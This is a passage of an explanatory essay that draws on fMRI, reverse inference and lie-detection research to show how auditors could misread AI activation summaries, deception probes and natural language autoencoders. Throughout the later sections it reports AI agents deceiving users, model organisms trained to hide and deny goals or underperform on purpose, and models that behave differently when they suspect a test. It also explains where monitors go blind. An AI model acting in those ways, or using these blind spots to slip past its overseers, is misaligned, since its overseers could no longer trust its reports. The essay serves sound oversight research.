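EEG mixes its sources but records their electrical activity. fMRI records an indirect effect of that activity, a change in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, but the vessels respond by letting more blood through, usually more than the neurons need. The blood then contains less oxygen-depleted haemoglobin than before. Because depleted haemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field inside the scanner and weakens the signal, having less of it makes the signal rise. This is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

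The steps are easier to follow with an equation that physiologists know as Fick's principle:

oxygen use = blood flow × fraction of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

If the arterial oxygen content stays the same, the fraction extracted changes with the ratio of oxygen use to blood flow. A smaller fraction means less depleted haemoglobin and a stronger signal. (Blood volume matters too, but the direction is usually clear without it.)

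In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use while people did mental arithmetic. In the areas where the BOLD signal rose, flow increased by 6.5 per cent on average and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. The fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood therefore fell by about 3 per cent (1.031 / 1.065 ≈ 0.97), and the signal rose as textbooks predict. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which oxygen use rises by 23 per cent but flow by only 5 per cent. The fraction extracted then rises by about 17 per cent (1.23 / 1.05 ≈ 1.17), so the BOLD signal falls even though the neurons are working harder.

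Whether the fMRI signal rises or falls depends on changes in both blood flow and oxygen use, but an ordinary scan gives only one number that combines them. To interpret it, neuroscientists have usually assumed that flow always changes more than oxygen use does. That assumption came largely from experiments on brain areas that process touch, sight and other senses.

Recent experiments on mice suggest that blood flow is itself a mixed signal. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a study in Nature proposing that blood flow reflects the interplay of two groups of brain cells. If that is right, different combinations of activity in the two groups could produce the same flow. The Transmitter reports that some changes in flow correlate with the animal's arousal and behaviour, which makes fMRI harder to interpret. Andrews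 (2026), in *A New View on Neurovascular Coupling*, reports that touch and pain produced different responses in the blood vessels of the mouse cortex even though overall neuronal activity was similar.

### The dispute over reversed signals

Epp and colleagues tested how often the BOLD signal and oxygen use fail to change in the same direction in people, as is usually assumed. They scanned 40 healthy volunteers with ordinary fMRI and also measured blood flow, blood volume and magnetic properties of the tissue to estimate oxygen use. In about 40 per cent of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, estimated oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. When arithmetic was compared with an easy control task, this mismatch occurred in 31 per cent of the voxels with a rising signal and 66 per cent of those with a falling one.

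To check whether mismatched voxel sizes had caused the effect, the researchers repeated the study on ten people with matched sizes and again found 40 per cent. They also looked at voxels whose signal rose when people recalled events from their own lives and fell when they did arithmetic. During recall, flow in these voxels rose by 5.9 per cent and oxygen use by 3.5 per cent, as expected. During arithmetic the signal fell, but flow barely changed and estimated oxygen use rose by 1.7 per cent. A permanent defect in how the scanner measures those voxels would not explain why they behaved normally in only one task.

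The main criticism is that the disagreement could come from noise. When a true change is small compared with the error in measuring it, the estimate often has the wrong sign. If the error follows a bell curve and the true change is a quarter of the error's standard deviation, this happens 40 per cent of the time. The neuroscientist Alexander Huth simulated a brain in which the BOLD signal and oxygen use always moved together, using effect sizes from the study and moderate noise. The two still appeared to move in opposite directions in about 40 per cent of voxels.

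The way Epp and colleagues calculated oxygen use in single voxels makes this more likely. To reduce noise, they derived the change in oxygen extraction from the BOLD signal itself and combined it with the measured flow. A rise in BOLD therefore counts as a fall in extraction, and the formula gives a fall in oxygen use unless the measured flow rises enough to offset this. If noise hid a real increase in a voxel's flow, the voxel would be classed as reversed.

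*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (eLife, 2026) reanalysed the usable data, from 38 of the 40 volunteers. Epp and colleagues had compared the directions of the group's typical changes. The reanalysis first tested whether the change in oxygen use in each voxel differed reliably from zero across people, and left the voxel unclassified if it didn't.

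| Voxels with a significant BOLD change | No reliable change in oxygen use | Same direction as BOLD | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| Rising signal | 73.6% | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| Falling signal | 83.7% | 1.7% | 14.6% |

eLife's assessment calls the case convincing. The journal's reviewers did find gaps in it. An unclassified voxel may be one where oxygen use really didn't change, or one where 38 people were too few to detect the change, and the analysis can't separate the two. A reviewer also asked whether the new way of selecting voxels had reduced the number of reversed ones, and whether the new way of calculating oxygen use had added to the 77.2 per cent.

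The reanalysis weakens the case for the 40 per cent figure. Where the signal rose, oxygen use almost always rose too in the voxels that could be classified. The original finding looks sounder for falling signals, where oxygen use rose in about nine in ten of the classifiable voxels. Noise alone is also a poor explanation for these reversals. Unless the errors all lean the same way, noise can turn at most about half of a set of matching signs into mismatches, and Epp and colleagues found reversals in 52 to 66 per cent of falling voxels, depending on the comparison. These data don't support reading a drop in the BOLD signal as a drop in neuronal activity, as some neuroscientists do.

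Epp and colleagues recommend measuring oxygen use more directly, but in their critics' results this more direct measure was noisier than the BOLD signal. In voxels with a significant BOLD change, estimates of oxygen use varied more than twice as much between people, relative to their average, as the BOLD signal did.

### What an activation summary leaves out

An activation summary also mixes many sources, but a person designs the mixture. Let s be the list of every activation that a model computes while processing a transcript. An average of those activations has the form y = Ls, and so does the score of a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The developer can state L exactly, which no EEG researcher can do. But if L has fewer rows than s has entries, some patterns of activity still don't show up in y, for the same reason as before.

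A feature with the value 0.1 on every token of a 100-token transcript has a mean of 0.1. It has the same mean in another 100-token transcript if its value is 10 on one token and 0 on the rest. The first pattern might be a faint background that accompanies any text on a certain subject, and the second might mark the one point where something relevant to the audit happened. The maximum distinguishes the two, since it is 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. But it doesn't distinguish the second from a transcript where the feature stays at 10 throughout.

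The problem grows with the length of the transcript. Suppose a detector's scores on ordinary tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the transcript has 10,000 tokens. An event that adds 10 to the score on one token raises the mean by 0.001. If the scores are independent, that is a tenth of the mean's standard error of 0.01, which is too little to notice. The event is easy to see in the maximum, because the highest of 10,000 ordinary scores would be about 4.

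A weak, steady signal instead shows up clearly in the mean and barely in the maximum. Adding 0.1 to every token's score moves the mean by ten standard errors and the maximum from about 4 to about 4.1. Scores on neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which makes the mean less precise than this, but the contrast remains. An auditor will therefore miss brief activity if given only means, and faint, lasting activity if given only maxima.

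Summaries across conversations can also hide rare activity. If a model sabotages its work in one conversation out of 10,000, an average over a month of use will hide it. So will the 99th percentile, which doesn't depend on how extreme the top 1 per cent of values are.

Averaging over units loses different information from averaging over tokens. Suppose a coding model represents a reviewer's presence as activations of (1, 0) in two units, and their absence as (0, 1). The average across the two units is 0.5 in both cases. Averaging each unit separately over tokens preserves the difference if it lasts.

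A list of the most active features can miss a signal spread across many weakly active ones. Ten features at 1 and a thousand features at 0.1 have the same total strength, measured as the sum of squared activations, which is 10 in both cases. If both groups are active at once, a list of the top ten features contains only the first group.

Separate averages also discard timing. Suppose feature A is active on the first two of four tokens. Feature B may be active on the same two tokens or on the other two, and each feature has a mean of 0.5 in both cases. If A were related to being observed and B to falsifying a result, an auditor would want to know whether they occurred together, and in which order. The developer would have to report token-by-token values, or at least the average of A multiplied by B, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

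| Summary | Strong activity on one token of many | Faint activity on every token | A pattern across many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each feature over the transcript | Lost | Kept | Kept if it lasts, but without timing |
| Maximum of each feature over the transcript | Kept | Lost | Peaks kept, but not whether they coincided |
| Ten most active features on each token | Kept if the feature makes the list | Usually lost | Lost if each part is weak |
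| One detector score per token | Kept if the detector responds to it | Recoverable by averaging the scores | Kept only in the combination that the detector measures |
| One average detector score per conversation | Lost | Kept if the detector responds to it | Kept only in that combination, and without timing |

A description in words doesn't fit in this table. It has no matrix L, so an auditor cannot calculate what it omits.

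### Questions that a summary can still answer

As in the EEG example, an auditor can use a linear summary to answer a question exactly if the quantity in question can be calculated by adding and subtracting the reported numbers. For example, an auditor can use means to tell whether a feature has become more active on average since the previous version of the model, but not whether it was active just before the model wrote a false report.

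A summary can sometimes limit the possible values without giving them exactly. Many methods for finding features produce only values of zero or more. If such a feature has a mean of 0.1 over 100 tokens, its values total 10, so no token can have exceeded 10 and at most two can have reached 5. A mean of exactly zero shows that the feature was never active on those tokens. This is one of the few ways a summary can establish an absence. It doesn't work for quantities that can be negative, since −5 and 5 also average to zero.

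If two versions of a model process the same text under the same conditions and their activation summaries differ, then their activations differed. But the activations may also have differed when the summaries match, because different activations can produce the same summary. An auditor who finds matching summaries before and after a model is retrained therefore can't conclude that nothing inside it changed.

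Auditors have a major advantage over EEG researchers if the developer cooperates. In the example with three sources, a third electrode that picked up only source 3 would have been enough to work out the activity of all three, but adding one to a living head requires surgery. A developer can run the transcript through the model again and compute a different summary, so an auditor who suspects that averaging has obscured a spike can ask for the maximum.

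The stimulation experiments also suggest a way to test a summary before relying on it. The developer could add a known pattern of activity to the model on one token of a long transcript. The auditor, who isn't told which transcript was changed, could then try to find the pattern from the summary alone. If the auditor fails, a summary of that type that shows nothing unusual is no evidence that similar activity was absent elsewhere. Success would not prove that the summary can reveal the model's natural activity, because the artificial pattern may be stronger or more compact than anything the model produces by itself. Mikulan and colleagues give the same warning about their electrical pulses, which are not natural brain signals.

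Brief activity may matter most for questions about a model's goals. If a coding model writes honest reports only to win a reviewer's approval, the internal evidence might appear only on the few tokens where the model represents whether anyone will read the report. Averaging activations over the whole session would nearly erase that evidence. A token-by-token record of the right feature would preserve it, but auditors would first have to know which feature to record.

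## Inferring a mental process from an active region or feature

Suppose a developer does supply a token-by-token record of a feature labelled "deceiving the user", and the feature is highly active while a coding model writes its test report. An auditor might infer that the model was deceiving its reviewer. Neuroscientists have often made this kind of inference from brain scans, and they have a method for working out how strongly the evidence supports it.

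### Reverse inference and Broca's area

In a typical imaging experiment, researchers give people a task that involves a certain mental process and look for the brain areas that become active. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) described an "epidemic" of reasoning in the other direction, called reverse inference. A researcher finds that area Z is active during a new task, recalls that earlier studies found Z active during process X, and concludes that the new task involves X. For example, one team scanned rats and found that the striatum, an area that responds to rewards, was more active while they suckled pups than after cocaine. The team concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

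The argument isn't logically valid, because Z may also be active during other processes. It can still make X more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task involves X before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the probability once the researcher has seen that Z is active. P(Z | X) and P(Z | not X) are the chances of seeing Z active with and without X. The rule is easier to use with odds:

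odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. A factor of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Poldrack estimated it for one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience, language and Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many comparisons showed activity inside a 20-mm-wide cube in that area.

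| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent), which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. A researcher who thought a task 50 per cent likely to involve language should raise that to 69 per cent after seeing the area active. By a convention credited to Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

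The table also shows that 199 of the 365 comparisons in which the area was active did not involve language. Anyone who picked one of those 365 at random and guessed "language" would be wrong more often than right, because the database held far more comparisons of other kinds.

### Selectivity and the value of weak evidence

Poldrack concluded that the strength of a reverse inference depends above all on selectivity, the extent to which an area responds to one process and not to others. Activity in an area that responds in 90 per cent of language tasks is weak evidence of language processing if the area also responds in 80 per cent of other tasks, since the Bayes factor is only 1.1. An area active in just 10 per cent of language tasks but 0.5 per cent of others provides much stronger evidence when it is active, with a Bayes factor of 20.

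A region's size affects its selectivity. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm, the factor rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 mm, the factor fell to 1.7. The region that anatomists often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so the evidence in a paper that reports "activity in Broca's area" usually falls at the weak end of this range.

His figures are rough because BrainMap covered only part of the literature and sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "memory", which may not match the processes that brains carry out. But the rule applies outside the laboratory too. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, which discusses legal and social uses of scans, points out that a pattern seen in anxious people is a sign of anxiety only if other mental states don't produce it.

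Defenders of reverse inference usually argue that weak evidence is still evidence. A move from 50 to 69 per cent is worth having if it takes little effort. Weak clues can also be combined, since independent Bayes factors multiply. Three independent clues with a factor of 2.3 each have a combined factor of about 12, enough to move a researcher from 50 per cent to 92. But independent clues are hard to find. If two areas both respond to mental effort of any kind, activity in both is closer to one clue than two.

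A researcher can also raise the prior by choosing the task well or using another kind of evidence. Poldrack gives the example of a study that inferred emotion from brain activity while people considered moral dilemmas. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate". In impersonal dilemmas, they took longer to answer "inappropriate". The researchers interpreted the delay in personal dilemmas as a sign of emotional conflict. This evidence came from response times, so it did not depend on what any brain area does.

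Poldrack concluded that reverse inference is imperfect but useful, partly because it suggests hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. In a companion article, Henson (2006) described one such test, which he called forward inference. Researchers look for conditions in which two theories predict different patterns of activity across the brain, then see which pattern appears.

### Commands to unresponsive patients

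Doctors have used reverse inference to find awareness in people who show no outward sign of it. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first case, which Adrian Owen and colleagues published in 2006. A 23-year-old woman was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. Owen's team put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine walking through her home. Each instruction produced a distinct increase in blood flow, and both resembled those of healthy volunteers.

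This inference has the same form as the one from Broca's area to language, but it is much stronger. Owen's team chose the instructions, knew when the patient heard them and could predict which areas should respond. If she had understood nothing, the same result would have required activity to appear in the right places at the right times and change when the instruction changed, so the task made P(Z | not X) small.

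The word "tennis" could set off a reflex in a brain that understands nothing. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* accounts for this possibility by separating patients whose brains process speech without evidence of conscious processing from those who follow commands. To pass a command test, a patient has to keep up the response for minutes, which takes memory and attention as well as hearing.

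According to the same review, about 10 per cent of patients in a vegetative state passed in the first large study. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) found a higher rate in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, which covered 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 112 who could follow commands at the bedside, 69 (62 per cent) failed the same kind of test.

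So most of the patients known to be able to follow commands failed the test. Some healthy volunteers also failed: their pass rates in the centres' earlier trials, each with 5 to 16 people, ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. Bodien and colleagues offer several reasons. Imagining an action for minutes is probably harder than squeezing a hand once, patients' alertness fluctuates, and the centres had set their statistical thresholds to avoid false positives.

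A positive result on a designed task can be strong evidence even when a negative result is weak evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose that patients who can follow commands pass 38 per cent of the time, like the visibly responsive group, and that patients who can't pass 5 per cent of the time by accident. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 0.38/0.05 = 7.6, and a failure has a factor of 0.62/0.95 = 0.65. A doctor who was 50 per cent sure that a patient could follow commands would be 88 per cent sure after a pass and 39 per cent sure after a failure. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, a pass would make the doctor 97 per cent sure, but a failure would still leave the doctor 39 per cent sure.

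Nobody has measured the true false-positive rate in unresponsive patients, because nobody can independently check who is aware. Bodien and colleagues infer from the design of the tests that it is low. Two of their findings suggest some caution. The share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which differed in their patients and methods. Among patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than expected by chance (kappa was between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the study found 60 passes among 241 patients, while an accidental pass rate of 5 per cent would yield only about a dozen with one test each, and somewhat more with two.

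An auditor can copy the design by setting up matched situations in which a particular internal response should appear in one and not in the other, rather than waiting for a "deception" feature to become active and then interpreting it. But a patient who imagines playing tennis is cooperating with the doctors, and a person or model with something to hide may not cooperate.

### Lie detection with fMRI

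Lie detection is the closest precedent in neuroscience for finding hidden intent. In the 2000s, several groups asked volunteers to lie in a brain scanner and trained software to tell lies from truth. Andrew Kozel's team had people "steal" a watch or a ring and then deny having taken either. In 2005 the team reported correctly identifying the stolen object for about 90 per cent of a new group of volunteers.

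Those volunteers lied about something trivial because the researchers had asked them to, and they had no reason to defeat the test. The test's accuracy falls sharply when people try not to be caught.

Detecting lies by reverse inference is difficult even when people cooperate. The brain areas that are more active during lies also help people hold back a first response, keep two accounts in mind and deal with conflict. An honest person who has been accused and is choosing words carefully may do all of this too.

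Courts in the United States have been unwilling to admit the scans. In 2010 a federal court in Tennessee excluded fMRI evidence that the psychologist Lorne Semrau had offered in his defence against health-care fraud charges, and an appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012. A company had scanned Semrau about two sets of allegations. The first scan indicated that he was truthful and the second that he was deceptive, so the company repeated the second and got a truthful result. The company's expert could say only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The judges were also concerned that nobody knew the error rate in real cases, where the person being scanned has a lot to lose.

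An auditor should ask the same two questions about a deception detector for AI: how often it is wrong in conditions like those of the audit, and whether its results apply to a single answer.

### Features with labels

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of patterns at a time. Šekrst and Geld stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, notes what they have in common and writes a label. Researchers can then check whether the label predicts the feature's activity on other text. A label that passes this check may still describe something that only tends to accompany what the feature responds to, and it may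 fail when the text changes.

A feature's label therefore corresponds to the second step of Poldrack's argument, that earlier studies found region Z active during mental process X. The label is also based on the feature's strongest responses, so it is weak evidence of what moderate activity means or how often the feature is active when the labelled concept is absent.

A feature labelled "deceiving the user" might respond when a model deceives somebody, but also to a detective story, a warning about phishing or a model's suspicion that the user is lying. If it is active in 60 per cent of deceptive test reports and 1 per cent of ordinary web pages, its Bayes factor measured against web pages is 60. But an auditor needs to tell deceptive test reports from honest ones. Reports of failed tests often mention errors and concealed faults, so the feature might also be active in 30 per cent of honest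 reports. The Bayes factor would then be 2, which is weaker evidence than that from Broca's area.

AI researchers have an advantage here over Poldrack, who had to rely on experiments others had published. A developer can run a model on thousands of honest and deceptive reports and count how often the feature is active and inactive in each group. An auditor who receives a list of labelled features should ask for these four counts and the reports used to produce them.

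### Deception probes

Researchers can train a probe without first labelling features. They collect activations from examples they have already sorted into honest and deceptive, then train a classifier to separate the two. In 2025 a team at Apollo Research reported that a simple probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in its tests, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses.

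Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. Because intent is hard to establish, they aimed more narrowly to detect statements that the model itself represents as false. In nearly all the training examples, the falsehood is evident from the transcript, such as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it just used.

Their test resembles the command test for patients in one respect. After each action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the answer "Yes" in one copy of the transcript and "No" in another, and use the difference between the probe's scores on the two copies. This cancels whatever the probe picks up from the subject matter alone.

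The researchers tried this on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best probes reached 98.7 and 98.0 per cent in two sets of simulated workplaces. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7 and 97.6 per cent, but cost far more to run.

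Hidden goals are a harder case, because the same denial, "I have no such goal", may be true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, by asking about goals the organism had and goals it didn't. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent. The AUROC was 81 and 83 per cent on two others, and 63 per cent on the last, a model trained to underperform in mathematics.

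Another result from the same study may be more useful to an auditor without access to activations. The study compared the probes with a measure that needs only output probabilities. After asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, this measure compares the probabilities of the admitting and the denying answer. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for the main probe. In these tests, looking inside the model gave little or no advantage over reading its output probabilities, although the probes were better at catching sabotage.

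One model organism shows how a probe can miss a goal the model has. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) identifies the customer as an enterprise, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free-tier customers.

| Customer in the system prompt | False denials caught | True denials flagged | Bayes factor of an alarm |
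|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 94% | 2% | 47 |
| Free tier | 2% | 2% | 1 |

The weights are the same in both rows, yet an alarm is strong evidence in the enterprise setting and no evidence on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free customers, one that doesn't represent itself as having the goal. Something similar may be true of the mathematics model, since the probe's AUROC rose from 63 to 93 per cent once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. A probe for known falsehoods responds to what the model represents at that moment, so it may miss a goal that the weights would produce under other instructions. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have no reason to suspect such a goal.

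(Whether the model uses the information that a probe detects is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) warns about how to read such scores. The team had nine models do everyday chores in simulated apps, under pressures such as a broken tool or a usage limit. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened, and the team trained probes on the judge's labels.

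These probes had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent, close to the figures in *Telling FIBS*. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of honest cases, they caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive ones, and at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent, they caught 18.9 per cent. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use because they flag a fifth or a half of honest cases. A handful of honest cases with very high scores barely affects that average, but it means the probes catch far fewer deceptive cases at strict thresholds.

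The probes in *AgentDecept* read the activations of a different model from the ones that had done the chores. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model and probed that. Any outside auditor with a set of transcripts could do the same without the developer's help. But the activations then come from a model processing the transcript, not the model that produced it, so they can help find reports that look false in context but can't distinguish two models that deny a goal in identical words.

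### Tools that turn activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in plain language. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) outlines the two main approaches. In one, researchers train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer specific questions about another model's activations. They train it on questions whose answers they can look up in the text that produced the activations. This leaves a gap for auditors, because no text gives the correct answers to questions about a model's goals.

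The other approach is the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model receives an activation pattern h and writes a short description. Another copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the pattern, producing ĥ. Training rewards both for making the squared distance ||h − ĥ||² small. If h̄ is the average pattern, researchers score the result as

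fraction of variance explained = 1 − E||h − ĥ||² / E||h − h̄||²

where E stands for the average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average pattern scores 0. Versions built for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do that, just as a library's shelf number is enough to find a book without describing its contents. They add that the training objective doesn't require readable English. The descriptions stay readable because researchers start the process from summaries of text and penalise drift away from that style.

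The descriptions contain false statements. Anthropic shows one that quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain them. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that such errors about the text do not become rarer with further training. They are easy to catch by checking the text. False statements about what the model wants or suspects could be just as common, but there is nothing to check them against. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

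Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how useful the descriptions are, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it to judge the age group of bloggers, the period in which books were written and the native language of people writing in English. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. The activations held information that the model did not use when it answered from the documents, and the descriptions revealed some of it.

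They also found that, as training continued, the descriptions kept getting better for rebuilding activations but, after an early peak, got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. This experimental result supports Šekrst and Geld, because the descriptions became less useful as their score improved. Bazzani and Mossing considerably reduced false statements by adding a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only assess claims that someone can verify, so the method doesn't cover claims about motives.

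The tool was also tested on averaged activations, which let it cover long transcripts with less compute. Some test models were keeping a secret word, which showed up mostly at the start of their replies, and the tool recovered it less often as the averaging window grew. Signs that a model had made up a fact were spread over the whole invented passage, and the tool detected them more often with wider windows, until the window became longer than the passage.

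Bazzani and Mossing cite other researchers' finding that several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is the most relevant finding for questions about goals, because a goal, in the sense of an internal cause, is largely a matter of what a model would do in other circumstances. A tool that can't help with this kind of prediction gives the auditor limited information about goals.

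Anthropic's best-known use of the method concerns evaluation awareness. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs in 16 per cent of cases that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of coding problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. When researchers made prompts more realistic or changed the internal signal directly, the measure changed as they expected.

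Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. They doubt that anyone has shown it to be a belief about being tested, because a state that registers artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark would produce the same results in all these checks. This is the problem Poldrack described, in which activity is reliably linked to a situation but several processes could account for it. The difference between 26 per cent and less than 1 per cent matters to an auditor under either reading, since a model that responds to artificial wording may also behave differently because of it.

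*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic sees monitoring activations as increasingly urgent. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If more of the reasoning goes unwritten, people who read only text will catch less. But natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, generate hundreds of tokens per activation, and Anthropic called it impractical to run them over every token of a long transcript. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In one auditing exercise, they greatly raised investigators' success rate, from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, but most attempts still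 failed.

### When deception is rare

Laboratory tests of deception detectors usually contain similar numbers of honest and deceptive examples, but deception may be very rare in ordinary use. If it is, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false.

Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive responses and flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses:

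| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.9 per cent. The Bayes factor of an alarm is 90, far above Jeffreys's threshold for strong evidence. But the odds of deception were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, so they are only about 1 to 111 after it. In *AgentDecept*, the probes caught 18.9 per cent of deceptive cases at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. With those figures, about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

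Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more than improving sensitivity. Even if the detector caught all 100 deceptive responses, only 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it kept its original sensitivity but its false-alarm rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms and 90 correct ones. About 47 per cent of its alarms would then be correct. To verify a false-alarm rate that low, however, the developer needs tens of thousands of responses known to be honest and similar to those the detector will encounter in use.

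The detector is still useful as a filter. It cuts a million responses to about 10,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, so the share of deceptive responses is about 90 times higher than before. A slower and more expensive check can then go through the remaining responses. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 deceptive responses and about 100 honest ones. Mistakes are rarely independent, because a response that is hard for one detector to classify is often hard for another. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that works this way. Its first layer is activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people.

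Judging the model as a whole instead of single responses is also difficult, because rare deceptive responses barely change the share that the detector flags. With the numbers above, it would flag 1 per cent of an entirely honest model's responses and 1.009 per cent of the partly deceptive model's. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to know the detector's false-alarm rate on this model's ordinary work to within less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

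Raising the prior, as Poldrack recommended, is more practical. If the auditor builds scenarios in which a model with the suspected aim would deceive 1 time in 10, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms will be correct. The auditor doesn't know in advance that the model has the aim, and if it doesn't, every alarm is false. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by the number of alarms, which will be about 99 in 1,000 responses if the model has the aim and about 10 if it doesn't. A low count is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the aim, it may have recognised the scenario as a test, or the scenario may have presented the user as a free-tier customer.

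## Decoding, unused information and false positives

A probe that separates false statements from true ones shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Neuroscientists had the same problem with pattern decoding, the brain-imaging counterpart of a probe. They also found that a large recording can easily produce effects that aren't real.

### How decoding works

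*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) illustrates the method with a simple experiment. People in an fMRI scanner look at stripes that tilt one way on some trials and another way on others.

1. They record the response of every voxel on every trial.
2. They choose a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They label each trial's pattern of activity with the tilt that the person saw.
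3. They train a classifier on some of the trials. It is usually linear, so it multiplies each voxel's response x by a weight w and adds up the results: score = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_Nx_N + b. Training adjusts the weights until one tilt gives positive scores and the other negative ones.
4. They test the classifier on trials that they held back, repeat the process with different trials held back, and average the results.

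Testing on new trials is essential because, if there are more voxels than trials, a linear classifier can almost always sort its training trials perfectly, even when the labels are random. On new trials, a classifier with nothing real to detect is right about half the time. Its chance of getting 28 or more out of 40 right is less than 1%, so a score of 28 is good evidence that activity in the region varied with the tilt.

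Decoding can find information that is lost in a region's average activity. In one early study, researchers could tell from activity in visual areas that people were looking at faces, even after leaving out the region best known for responding to faces.

### Information that the system may not use

Many neuroscientists have treated successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain region represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. In their sense, a representation carries information and also plays a role in the system because of that information, but decoding tests only whether the information is present.

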